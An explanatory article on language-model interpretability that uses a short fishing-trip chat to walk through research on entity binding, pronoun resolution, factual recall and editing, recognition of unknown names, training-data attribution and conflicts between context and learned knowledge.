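| Exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Exact position alone did worse than treating every group as equally likely, because it gives no probability to nearby groups. The full formula's average of 0.95 measures the similarity between distributions, not how often the formula picked the right word. It comes from runs in which the researchers made the mechanisms indicate different answers. When they made the positional signal agree with one of the other two, the model consistently gave the answer that both indicated.

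The general pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and when the phrasing varied. When the researchers inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the lexical signal weakened and the positional signal nearly vanished across the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts. This should not be a problem in the fishing chat, which has only two people and two objects, but a packing list for twenty people would be harder.

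### One word, two people

When the model reaches "bucket", it is processing a statement about Tom, but the vector may also contain information about Ana. Bogdan and Lindsey tested whether a single vector can keep two people's attributes apart. They wrote 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight fictional characters in four sentences each. Every description implied one of fifteen traits, such as patience or bravery. They recorded the vector at the full stop of each sentence, in layer 45 of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers.

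An ordinary probe assumes that the model encodes "patient" in the same way wherever the information appears. Bogdan and Lindsey instead trained several linear classifiers together, each of which could learn a different encoding, or slot. For each character, a further component learned how much weight to give each slot at a given point in the text. With four slots, the predicted probabilities for character e are:

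prediction(e) = softmax(α₁W₁h + α₂W₂h + α₃W₃h + α₄W₄h)

The vector h is the model's state at the full stop, each W is one slot's classifier, and the α terms are the weights for that character. Softmax is the same exponential formula that produces attention weights.

At every full stop, the probe predicted the trait of each character introduced so far. It was right 29.7% of the time with one slot, 47.0% with two, and 56.3% with four. Of the 144 predictions for each prompt, 32 concern the character being described at that point and 28 the one just before. A probe that could identify only the current character's trait and guessed the rest would score about 27%, and one that could also identify the previous character's would score about 46%. So the second slot seems to have added mainly information about the previous character.

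The separate predictions support this. The probe was nearly perfect on the current character, strong on the previous one and much weaker on earlier ones, though it still detected the first character in the list easily. One slot specialised in the current character and another in the previous one. The two slots' weights had a correlation of only 0.11, so the model encodes "this person is patient" and "the previous person was patient" in largely different directions.

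A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Bogdan and Lindsey ran four further experiments on lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." In each, they changed the vectors at either a character's own words or the next character's words, and measured the effect on the model's answer.

| Question to the model | Altering the character's own words | Altering the next character's words |
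|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Changed the answer | Changed the answer |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | No clear effect | Changed the answer |
| Is anyone tall? | Changed the answer | Almost no effect |
| What is the tall character's name? | Changed the answer | Almost no effect |

To answer "Who came after Alice?", the model evidently uses information stored at the words about Bob, which records that the previous person was Alice. This works like an induction head for whole people, with Alice as A and Bob as B. The question about opposite traits also draws on both slots, and the experiment located the comparison in the feed-forward steps. But to find out whether anyone is tall, the model uses the words about Alice, even though a probe could read the same fact at the words about Bob. "What did Ana take?" resembles the question about whether anyone is tall, so the model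 presumably retrieves the net from the words about Ana, not from any copy of that information at "Tom took the bucket".

### "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food"

If a model retrieves facts only from the current slot, it should have trouble with a sentence that ties two people to the same word. Bogdan and Lindsey tested this with pairs of sentences such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." The model then had to complete a statement about what one of them prepares or consumes. Here the word "food" has to be linked both to Alice as the person who prepares it and to Bob as the person who consumes it. In the fishing chat, "Ana packed and Tom carried the net" would pose the same problem, but the user's actual sentence gives each person a separate object.

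The test had 400 prompts, and the models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Chance was 50%. A model could reach 75% by storing only one of the two links at each object and guessing the other, so a score of 75% does not show that it stored both. Qwen3-32B did barely better than chance. Several much larger models, including Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Llama-3.3-70B, regularly gave wrong answers, and Bogdan and Lindsey also list GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 3.5 among those that struggled. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

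Two control conditions suggest that the shared word was the problem. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food." They also did much better with "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob", where the model can store one link at each name.

How the successful models do it remains unknown. They may keep a separate combined vector for each person and action, or they may put one link at "food" and the other at the full stop. These models are closed, so Bogdan and Lindsey could test only the models' answers. Bogdan and Lindsey also point out that a model allowed to reason in writing will often split the sentence into two simple ones first, which removes the difficulty. The weakness may therefore rarely show in a chatbot with reasoning switched on.

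### When user and assistant take turns

The fishing chat also has a reply from the chatbot between the mention of Ana and the word "she". Bogdan and Lindsey repeated the probe on conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing eight characters, and again found the current and previous slots. During each speaker's turn, the previous slot held the character from the other speaker's last turn.

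Another slot held characters that the current speaker had described earlier. In the assistant's later turns, it held a character the assistant had described, and in the user's later turns, one the user had described. The model therefore encoded an earlier character according to whether it came from the same side of the conversation as the current text, rather than keeping permanent slots for the user and the assistant.

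The user's characters persisted somewhat more strongly into later turns than the assistant's. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that training may have caused this, since a reply should depend more on the user's message than the other way round. In another version, the user and the assistant each described themselves in one of their turns, and the encoding was mostly the same as for fictional third parties.

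They describe the extra slots as fragile. The slots appeared only under certain conditions and varied between model families, and their clean structure broke down when a speaker described several characters in one turn. The user in the fishing chat introduces Ana and Tom together, so the slots for older characters may not apply there. The distinction between current and previous characters was more robust and held in every format and model they tested.

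### From "she" to Ana

All these binding results come from tests that use simpler language than real chat. The sentences are short and regular or follow a fixed list format, and the question usually names the person or trait to look up. "She left it on the bank" refers to Ana only as "she", so the model has to link "she" to Ana before a lexical signal can lead from Ana to the net.

In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) found an attention head that appears to make such a link in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. In "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the head attends from "her" to "Mary" and from "he" to "John". When the researchers added "them", the head attended from it to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". They think the head represents which words refer to the same person. Later heads use information about the people to choose the next pronoun.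 These heads attend to both Mary and her sister when the model is about to write "them", but mainly to Mary if the sentence has "her bike" instead of "her sister".

The attention from "he" to "John" is suggestive because Mary and her sister are both closer. In this template, however, "he" always refers to the first person mentioned, so the head could find the right name by its grammatical role or position without using gender. In the patching experiments, altering the head had an effect of about 25% on how likely the model was to write a plural pronoun next, but this doesn't establish that the model's interpretation of an earlier "he" depends on the head. Dang and colleagues found similar circuits in two other small models, but acknowledge that the circuit may not be specific to reference.

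*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and found less evidence of careful tracking. In its texts, a technician is called "they", then a customer is called "she", and the model has to choose a pronoun for the technician. A model that tracks the technician should choose "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun will choose "she", and one that follows a stereotype about technicians will choose "he". The task is easy for people, but in a 2024 study by Gautam and others, adding a single sentence about another person cut models' accuracy by 34%.

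Trinley and colleagues used a refined form of activation patching and found all three influences inside the models. They then fitted a formula that combines the three, much like the one for Ana's net, and its predictions had a similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 with the models' probabilities. Recency and stereotype accounted for most of this similarity. Leaving the link between the technician and "they" out of the formula made little difference in most models, and in one it improved the fit from 0.953 to 0.975. However, high scores are easy to get on this measure, since they ranged from 0.70 to 0.98 even when recency and stereotype were both left out.

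In their experiments, some attention heads retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun, while competing heads copy the pronoun as a word. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling one of the word-copying heads raised accuracy from 46% to 90% on 50 test examples. The model evidently had the information it needed, but copying the latest pronoun overrode it. In OLMo-2-1B, disabling 11 of the heads that retrieve the pair cut accuracy from 94% to 16%. The model could have lost the ability to track which pronoun goes with which occupation, or it could have lost a stereotype that produced the right answers. In the published example, the correct pronoun for the technician is "he", which is also the stereotypical one.

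Both studies tested which pronoun a model writes for a person it has already read about. The fishing chat reverses this task, since the user writes "she" and the model has to work out who she is. Models probably use some of the same mechanisms for both tasks, but neither study shows this. Both studies also used open models that are smaller or older than the leading chatbots. Trinley and colleagues note that reasoning models make different mistakes on this task and may use different mechanisms.

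A more direct test would use two versions of the chat and copy the vector at "she" from one into the other. In the first version, Ana takes the net and Tom takes the bucket. In the second, Tom takes the net and another woman, Eva, takes the bucket. If the answer followed the copied vector, that would show that the model uses the vector at "she" to make the link. It would not show why the model linked "she" to Ana, which depends on what it learned about names in training.

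## How knowledge from training enters the reading

The knowledge that connects "Ana" with "she" and fishing with riverbanks comes from the model's weights. Researchers have mostly studied how a model draws on knowledge in its weights in a simpler setting, where a sentence names a subject and a relation and the next word completes a fact about the subject. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the subject is the Space Needle, the relation is location in a city, and the attribute to recall is "Seattle".

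### Damaging a name and repairing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They ran a model three times on each sentence. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which removed much of the information about what the sentence was naming. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state from the first run. With P for the probability of the correct word, the effect of that state is:

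indirect effect = P(noise, one state restored) − P(noise)

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct word by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

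States at the end of the sentence also had strong effects, as expected, because the model produces its answer from there. The new finding was the early site. The model seems to retrieve information about the Space Needle while it is still processing the name, before it reaches "is in downtown".

Meng and colleagues proposed that feed-forward steps in the middle layers recall the facts. The feed-forward formula makes this easier to picture when written as a sum:

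FeedForward(h) = σ(w₁ · h + β₁) u₁ + σ(w₂ · h + β₂) u₂ + … + b₂

Here each w is a row of the matrix W₁, each β is a number from b₁, and each u is a column of W₂. Each row works as a pattern, and if the vector h matches it, the layer adds the corresponding u to the residual stream. If w₁ matched the Space Needle and u₁ pointed towards Seattle, processing the name would be enough to add "Seattle". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) sets out an idealised case like this for Michael Jordan. Real models are messier because they represent far more features than they have neurons, so they spread each feature over many neurons.

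### From the name to the answer

A model that has retrieved a dozen facts about the Space Needle still has to select the city to complete a sentence about where it is. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this process in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly, and found three steps.

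Early feed-forward layers first add information about the subject to the vector at the last token of its name. Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens to that vector, took the 50 top-ranked tokens, and measured the share that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. The share reached nearly half in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the top tokens in layer 40 of GPT-2 included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". Switching off several consecutive early feed-forward steps cut the share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

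Next, information about the relation reaches the last position. To show this, the researchers blocked the last position from attending to other words, a few layers at a time. Blocking the words outside the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 35–45%, and blocking the name itself lowered it by up to 60%. Blocking the name had its effect in later layers, so information about the relation arrives before information about the subject.

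Attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute. For 68.2% of the sentences in GPT-2, at least one attention layer's update to the last position had the model's eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward steps. On average, the attribute ranked about 1,000th in the subject's vector and first in the update, so the heads were not simply copying whatever was most prominent in that vector.

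The attention heads themselves store some of the knowledge. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of at least one head mapped a token of the name to the attribute. These percentages depend on translating internal vectors or weights into words, which Geva and colleagues acknowledge is only approximate.

### What this suggests about "Ana" and "bank"

The enrichment step does not depend on a question, so the model could add what it has learned about the name "Ana" while processing the first message, before "she" appears. In the Space Needle sentence, a head carries the attribute "Seattle" to the end. Ana's gender would instead help the model find her. It would be part of the key that a head at "she" matches, and the head would then carry whatever identifies Ana. This is an extrapolation from findings about famous people, places and products, as neither Meng's nor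 Geva's team tested first names or gender.

Some of the information may be present before the first layer. When Geva and colleagues applied the same word count to the starting vectors, the best token in each name scored 19.3% on average in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J. The starting vector of a common name like "Ana", which probably takes one token, may therefore already contain the name's usual gender. With a rare name that takes four tokens, more would depend on the early layers combining them.

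Training supplies a tendency across many texts, which may be wrong about this particular Ana. The tendency would be weaker for "Sam", and if the user had gone fishing with Sam and Tom, "she" might point to Sam only because Tom is so unlikely to be a woman. The stereotypes about technicians in Trinley and colleagues' experiments may enter the reading in the same way. The user can also contradict the tendency by writing that Ana is a man, and the model then has to weigh the context against its training.

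The same kind of enrichment could supply the association between fishing and riversides, although "fishing" doesn't name something with attributes such as a birthplace or an owner.

### What later work revised

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, from April 2026, still treats the three steps as the standard account. It also lists refinements, including that several mechanisms each add to the right answer's score, and that researchers can isolate the relation at the last position and transplant it into another prompt. In its own experiments, the range of answers a relation allows predicted how well a probe could detect that relation and how much individual heads specialised in it.

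The roles of feed-forward steps and attention in recalling facts are less settled. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking early feed-forward layers badly damaged recall in GPT and LLaMA models. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, blocking early attention layers also substantially damaged recall. The paper concludes that these models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

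That conclusion may go too far. A second test in the same paper cut the layers where the traced effect was most concentrated. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, this reduced the effect by only 8.25% for attention, compared with 83.55% for feed-forward layers. The paper treats the first test as more reliable for attention. But early attention also joins the tokens of a name, and a model that can't combine "Space" and "Needle" won't retrieve "Seattle", no matter where the fact is stored in its weights.

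Results from diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right, also fit this explanation. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restored parts of the early layers at the subject's tokens and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Restoring attention in the first layer alone scored 0.238, restoring the next eight feed-forward steps scored 0.781, and restoring both scored 0.943. No single feed-forward step contributed more than about 0.03. Early attention seems to prepare the name, and the feed-forward steps then seem to retrieve the facts together.

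The transformer design allows more than one way to recall a fact. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a network can select the right attribute with a feed-forward step while its attention treats every token equally, and that another network can do it with attention heads alone, one for each relation. Researchers have to measure which method a given chatbot uses.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

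If a particular layer holds a fact, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME, to test this. It treats the matrix W₂ in one feed-forward layer as a memory that converts keys into values (these are separate from the keys and values in attention). To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME computes a key k\* for the Space Needle and a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", then replaces the matrix W with:

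Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Λ is a vector scaled so that Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. The formula makes this change while altering other stored associations as little as possible. On a test set of 10,000 facts, the edited GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

This looked like strong support for the idea that the edited layer had held the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked it one fact at a time, with 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. Causal tracing placed many of them in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and a related method normally edit. The edits still worked. The researchers scored each edit by how far it raised the probability p of the new answer, as a share of the possible rise:

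rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

Edits did not generally score higher when tracing had found a large effect for that fact at the edited layer, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. At layer 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

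ROME averaged 99% at layer 6 and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. This is also a problem for the original argument, because the success of an edit that works at almost any layer can't show where the fact was stored before. A likely explanation is that the layers' contributions add together in the residual stream, so a large push towards "Paris" from one layer can outweigh the contributions towards "Seattle" from all the others. Hase and colleagues did find a relationship between tracing results and edit success when they redesigned the edit to resemble causal tracing, with noise on the subject, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

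Causal tracing also restores states, and a state in layer 15 contains what all the earlier layers added. So the evidence that models retrieve facts while processing a name is fairly good, but it doesn't show that one layer's weights store a given fact.

### Familiar and unfamiliar names

A model can only enrich a name with facts that it learned in training, and most people called Ana never appeared there. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals of whether a model recognises a name. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from thousands:

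h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction is a feature, and its activation is zero for most inputs. The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they then took the share of known entities that activated it and subtracted the share of unknown ones.

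The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers, and they worked across all four types of entity. One feature was active for "12 Angry Men", while another was active for the non-existent "20 Angry Men" and the misspelled "Michael Joordan". This "unknown" feature also tended to be active for the titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour in the chat version of the smaller model, Gemma 2 2B. They added a multiple of a feature's direction to the vectors at the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. Adding the unknown feature made the model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Refusals fell sharply when they removed the unknown feature's direction from the model's weights. Adding the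 known feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. The additions were large, about twice the length of the vectors they changed, and the effects were weaker in the two larger models tested.

The features also affected the extraction step. Heads that extract attributes paid more attention to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown feature reduced their attention even to a known name. The model can therefore fail to retrieve facts it has because it doesn't recognize the name.

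The opposite failure, answering without knowing the fact, is more troublesome for users. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for declining to answer are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements, occur when this suppression misfires. A name may be familiar enough to switch off the refusal even though the model never learned the fact in question. The model still has to produce a next word, and the most likely one may be a plausible guess.

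Recognizing a name may also bring in facts about the wrong person. If the user's fishing companion were named Michael Jordan, the early layers would presumably add facts about basketball to the name, though the chat is about someone else. That shouldn't harm the answer to "What should I fetch?", but it could affect the answer to a question about what to buy him for his birthday.

Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew an entity, and it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones. Adding the known feature pushed it slightly further towards "yes", so the recognition signal has some influence on what the model says about its own knowledge. In another test, a feature measured just before the answer could partly predict mistakes, scoring 73.2 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. A model's internal state can therefore contain some warning of an error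 even when its reply contains none.

### Looking for the source documents

Even a complete map of how the weights supply "Ana is usually a woman's name" would not show which documents the model learned this from. In their survey, Barez and colleagues review the two main ways researchers look for these documents.

Verbatim matching searches the training text for passages that also appear in the model's output. OLMoTrace does this across trillions of tokens using a suffix array, an index of every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Software can search this index for a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. Starting from each word of the output, OLMoTrace finds the longest exact match, then discards any match that lies inside a longer one. In one example, it links several phrases from a model's short biography of Celine Dion to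 the training text.

Matching a reply against training documents measures shared wording. A match can suggest that the model memorised a passage, but the model might have produced the same words without it. "Fetch the net" could match hundreds of documents about tennis or butterflies, and none would explain why the model linked "it" to the net. The knowledge that Ana is probably a woman may never be stated in the reply.

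Influence functions estimate something closer to a cause. They ask how a measured quantity M would change if training had given one document slightly more weight. For the fishing chat, M could be the logit of "net" minus the logit of "bucket". If θ stands for the model's weights and L for the training loss, which measures prediction error, the influence of document z is:

influence(z) = −∇M(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

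The last term gives the direction and strength of the document's push on the weights. The matrix H describes how the loss over all the training data curves around the current weights, which determines how far the weights would move in response to that push. The first term converts that movement into a change in M. Removing one of n documents changes M by roughly −influence/n. If a document had an influence of 2,000 in a training set of a million documents, removing it would lower the preference for "net" by about 0.002 (these numbers are also invented).

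The method can find relevant documents that share no exact phrase with the output. But the basic formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that H has an inverse, and neither is usually true for a large network. Newer versions replace H with a matrix that can be inverted. They approximate the inverse because the full matrix, with a row and a column for every weight in the model, is too large to invert exactly. Barez and colleagues warn that approximation errors can build up and that results vary between training runs. Retraining the model on many random subsets of the data would test influence more directly, but it would take too much computation for a large chatbot.

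Neither method shows that a particular document caused a particular reading. A match shows only an overlap in wording. An influence score estimates how an output would change if one document's weight in training changed slightly, and the output alone is weak evidence of the reading behind it. A common association may not come from any single document. A model could have learned from millions of sentences that Ana is usually a woman's name, and would have learned it just as well without any one of them.

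Both methods also need the training text, which the chatbot normally does not have. Training adjusts the model's weights, but it does not give the model a list of documents to consult or label the weights to show where each association came from. A search tool can add documents to the context, but the model may not have trained on them. If the user asks where the chatbot learned that Ana is a woman's name, it generates the answer from the same weights, and any book or website it mentions may be just a plausible guess.

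## What happens when the conversation contradicts training

Suppose the user's second message in the fishing chat opens with an extra line: "In this story Ana is a man and Tom is a woman." Now "she" should mean Tom and "it" the bucket, so the right answer is to fetch the bucket. But the model learned in training that Ana is usually a woman's name and Tom a man's, and this still favours the net.

Researchers call this a context-memory conflict, because the context supports one answer and training knowledge supports another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes it from contradictions between two parts of the context and from inconsistencies within training knowledge. The fishing chat doesn't contradict itself, since the first message never stated anyone's gender.

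The new line comes after "Ana" and "Tom" in the first message, so it can't change the vectors there, which may already carry the usual genders of those names. At "she", attention heads can copy information from both those vectors and the new line, and the residual stream can carry both signals to the end of the computation. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose the new line adds 3 to the logit of "bucket" and the usual genders add 2 to the logit of "net". If nothing else separates the two words, "bucket" has a 73% chance and "net" has 27%. If the usual genders added more than 3, "net" would be the more likely answer.

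Most experiments on these conflicts use facts such as capital cities, where one answer comes from the model's weights and the other from the text. The fishing chat differs because both "net" and "bucket" are in the text, and training only influences which person the model links to "she".

### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024), Jin, Cao and colleagues told models that the capital of France is Rome and then asked for the capital of France. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the false statement.

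In GPT-2 XL, the last position first received information about the question, much as in ordinary factual recall. Attention heads in later layers then brought in possible answers. The learned answer, Paris, came partly from "France" in the false statement, and the answer in the text came from "Rome". When the model gave the learned answer, blocking attention to the false answer made the learned one more likely, while blocking attention to the country's name made it less likely.

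Jin and colleagues concluded that some attention heads (memory heads) retrieve what the model learned in training, while others (context heads) copy from the text. To score a head as a context head, the researchers replaced "Rome" in the text with a meaningless token, ran the model, and patched the head's output from that run into the original run while holding the other heads fixed. The score was the resulting fall in the model's preference for "Rome" over "Paris".

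They then pruned heads by setting their outputs to zero. Pruning context heads raised the average share of answers that came from training from 49.7% to 93.7% across eight models. Pruning memory heads raised the share that came from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%. Pruning the heads they had found using facts about capital cities also worked for other facts, though unevenly. In GPT-2 XL, pruning context heads raised the share of answers from training from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages, but only from 37.2% to 50.9% for countries.

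One of their side experiments is closer to the fishing chat. When the prompt stated the true capital and then a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true one 97.6% of the time, copying the word from the text instead of recalling it. Training knowledge may therefore influence which of two words in the context a model copies. But the true statement came first in the published template, so some of the preference could be for the earlier sentence.

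### Heads that change roles

A head that copies "Rome" from a single false sentence might behave differently when a whole paragraph supports Rome. Li, Chen and Tong (2025) tested this in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, using prompts that contained no false text, one false sentence, or a coherent paragraph supporting the false answer. They worked mainly with a small, 26-layer Gemma model.

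Removing almost any component made the learned answer less likely when there was no false text, but more likely when the prompt included the coherent paragraph. Results for the single sentence were mixed. Removing a step made the learned answer more likely in all three conditions for only six of the 26 attention steps and only one feed-forward step.

Individual heads were inconsistent too. The table lists the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer after a single sentence, and shows how much removing each one changed that probability in each condition.

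| Head removed | Single false sentence | Coherent paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

After a single sentence, all four look like memory heads by Jin and colleagues' definition, although Li and colleagues label them context heads. With the paragraph, two of them supported the false answer instead. Li and colleagues conclude that influential heads carry both signals at once, which they call a superposition of contextual information and parametric memory. The dominant signal depends on what earlier layers have put into the residual stream.

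They also showed that one head can do both jobs in a two-layer transformer simple enough to analyse by hand. In that model, the answer in the text wins if:

exp(C₁) · C₃ > exp(C₂) · C₄

C₁ is the head's attention score for the answer in the text, and C₂ is its score for the subject of the fact. C₃ measures how strongly the head writes out a word it copies, and C₄ measures how strongly it writes out the fact it learned about the subject. If C₃ and C₄ are equal, the source with the higher attention score determines the head's answer. Li and colleagues proved that, under further simplifying assumptions, ordinary training can produce a head like this.

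If a head's role depends on its input, removing several heads at once can backfire, because each removal changes the input to later heads. In the coherent condition, the learned answer started with a probability of 0.03. Changing the single most helpful component raised it to 0.12, changing the top three raised it to 0.24, but changing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. *Memory vs. Context?* cites these findings as a reason to doubt that changing a single head will reliably steer a model towards either source.

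### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed a method called JuICE (Just Run Twice) to deal with this interference. It first scales each head's output up or down on a few examples (four in the main experiments) and measures the effect on the probability of the desired answer. It keeps only heads that don't reduce that probability under any type of conflict, then selects a few of the most effective.

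To answer a question, the model first runs normally while the software saves the outputs of the selected heads. During the second run, the software changes each of these heads as follows:

new output = output in second run + α × output in first run

The number α can be positive or negative. Suppose the desired answer is "Paris", and in the first run a late head lowers the score of "Paris" by 2. In the second run, a change to an earlier head alters the late head's input, so the late head raises the score by 1. Setting the late head's output to zero would remove that increase. JuICE with α = −1 instead subtracts the head's first-run output, so its contribution becomes 1 − (−2) = 3.

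Li and colleagues measured how often models answered six sets of factual questions correctly despite misleading text. The table gives average accuracy with no false text, one false sentence and a coherent false paragraph, in that order.

| Method | Gemma | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 78.1%, 11.3%, 0.2% | 82.5%, 25.9%, 0.2% |
| Written instruction to use memory | 78.1%, 29.6%, 10.5% | 82.5%, 55.0%, 19.8% |
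| Pruning, as in Jin and colleagues | 61.2%, 41.1%, 42.4% | 80.6%, 82.0%, 54.5% |
| Same heads as JuICE, one run | 76.7%, 59.4%, 52.7% | 80.2%, 74.4%, 71.1% |
| JuICE | 79.1%, 75.3%, 73.4% | 82.2%, 82.5%, 83.0% |

JuICE also helped when the right answer was the one in the text. On five datasets of this kind, it raised average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2% in Gemma and from 34.9% to 66.6% in Llama 2. Li and colleagues report that it beat the alternatives in most cases across all 11 datasets and six model architectures.

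The gap between one run and two is good evidence that changes to heads interfere with each other. But JuICE's success doesn't show how a model resolves a conflict when nobody intervenes. Hase and colleagues found a similar limit: successfully editing a fact doesn't show where the model stored it. The six models were also base models, without the further training that turns a model into a chatbot.

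### Heads that process the question

*The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) studied instruction-tuned models, which are closer to current chatbots. It used attribution, a method that works backwards from an answer and gives each component of the model a share of the credit for it. For each attention head, it took the average credit when the model answered from a passage that contradicted its training and subtracted the average credit when the model answered correctly with no passage. It called the 100 heads with the highest differences "in-context heads" and the 100 with the lowest "parametric heads".

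In Llama 3.1 8B, removing parametric heads made answers much worse when the model had no passage, but had little effect when it answered from one. Removing them even helped slightly when the passage contradicted training. Removing in-context heads made answers from a passage worse, as expected, but also hurt answers without one.

The researchers traced this to two kinds of in-context heads. Some, mostly in the middle layers, process the question, and the model needs them whether or not there is a passage. Others, mostly in later layers, copy the answer. When the researchers took the outputs of the question-processing heads from one prompt and inserted them into a biography with no question after it, Llama answered the missing question 94.75% of the time, compared with 18% for randomly chosen heads.

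This finding is compatible with Li and colleagues' rejection of separate groups, because ranking heads by a score and taking the two extremes will always produce two groups. Kahardipraja and colleagues also didn't test whether their heads keep the same roles when a false passage becomes more persuasive.

The researchers used the copying heads to build a probe that detects whether an answer comes from the text or from training. It scored at least 94 out of 100 in the three models they tested, where guessing would score 50. In the fishing chat, such a probe would probably label both "net" and "bucket" as coming from the text. It could entirely miss the influence of training, which comes earlier, when the model links "she" to a person.

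### One direction that sets reliance on the text

If many heads carry both signals, something must determine which one prevails. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for this mechanism using prompts that contained a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely only on it. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on this task, then patched the outputs of attention layers between runs that differed only in the instruction.

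Patching layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer, even though the answer appeared only later. Layer 24 was important for retrieving both the learned answer and the one in the text. The researchers suspect that this layer loads one or the other depending on a signal from earlier layers. That would fit Li and colleagues' view that a component's role depends on its input.

They found that signal in a single direction in the residual stream. If h is the vector at the last position after layer 16 and u is a vector of length 1 in that direction, they replaced h with:

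h′ = h − (u · h)u + cu

The formula replaces the component of h along u with c and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Setting c to 6 should make the model follow the text, while setting it to −6 should make it follow its training. For example, after reading that London is the capital of France, the model should answer "London" at 6 and "Paris" at −6.

Minder and colleagues removed the written instruction and counted a question as correct only if the model answered correctly under both settings of the direction. The fine-tuned model succeeded on 83% of questions, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction instead. The same direction worked on 73% of questions in the ordinary chat version of the model, which had never been trained on the task and did far worse with written instructions. They found similar directions in a Gemma and a Mistral model.

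Moving along this direction clearly changes which source the model uses. The researchers found the direction with explicit instructions, so it is less certain that a chatbot uses it when a user merely writes "In this story Ana is a man". The effect was also weaker when the text changed one step of a calculation instead of stating the answer. For the question "What is (5 + 1)/2?", a false statement that 5 + 1 = 8 is harder for the model to use than one that the answer is 7. The line about Ana and Tom is like the statement about 5 + 1, because the model still has to work out that "she" is Tom and that Tom took the bucket.

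### The task changes which source wins

Current chatbots usually follow a plain statement in the text, even a false one. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put a sentence with a wrong detail, such as the wrong director or author, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When told to use their own knowledge, the five models tested followed the false sentence only 6% to 71% of the time.

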